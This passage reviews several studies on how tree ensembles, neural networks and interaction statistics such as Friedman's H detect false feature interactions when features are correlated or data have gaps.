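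Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained boosted trees, random forests and neural networks on 12 known functions, with 50,000 or 500,000 observations and correlations of up to 0.5. One function was a sum of 20 linear terms, so it had no interactions. Even with 500,000 observations and no correlation, both tree-based models showed interactions for it, while the neural network did not. The boosted trees showed them even though they were very accurate, with a mean squared distance from the true function of 0.04, compared with a noise variance of 1. The false interactions became more common and more severe as the correlation increased. Liu and colleagues judged this from plots of individual predictions and did not report error rates, so the study does not measure how much correlation worsens the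 problem.

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports a random forest fitted to 1,000 simulated observations. Using only the numerator of the H-statistic removed most of the false interactions among noise features, but a moderate one remained between two correlated features. The statistic uses partial dependence, so that interaction may lie partly in regions without data, where ALE would give it less weight.

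*Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017) tests its method on data in which the true interaction involves eight of 100 features. The method trains a series of forests, each giving more weight to the features that mattered in the previous one, and looks for features that often occur in the same branches. The results were fairly stable when features were moderately correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, the method recovered the full interaction only in the fifth iteration, along with many more false interactions, because inactive features replaced active ones they were correlated with.

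Sorokina and colleagues showed that a region without data can increase the measured interaction between two features that do not interact. They generated data from the additive function $x_1^3+x_2^3$, with both features uniform between −10 and 10, and measured an interaction strength of 0.024 with Friedman and Popescu's software. After they deleted every observation in which both features were positive and retrained the model, the strength rose to 0.082.
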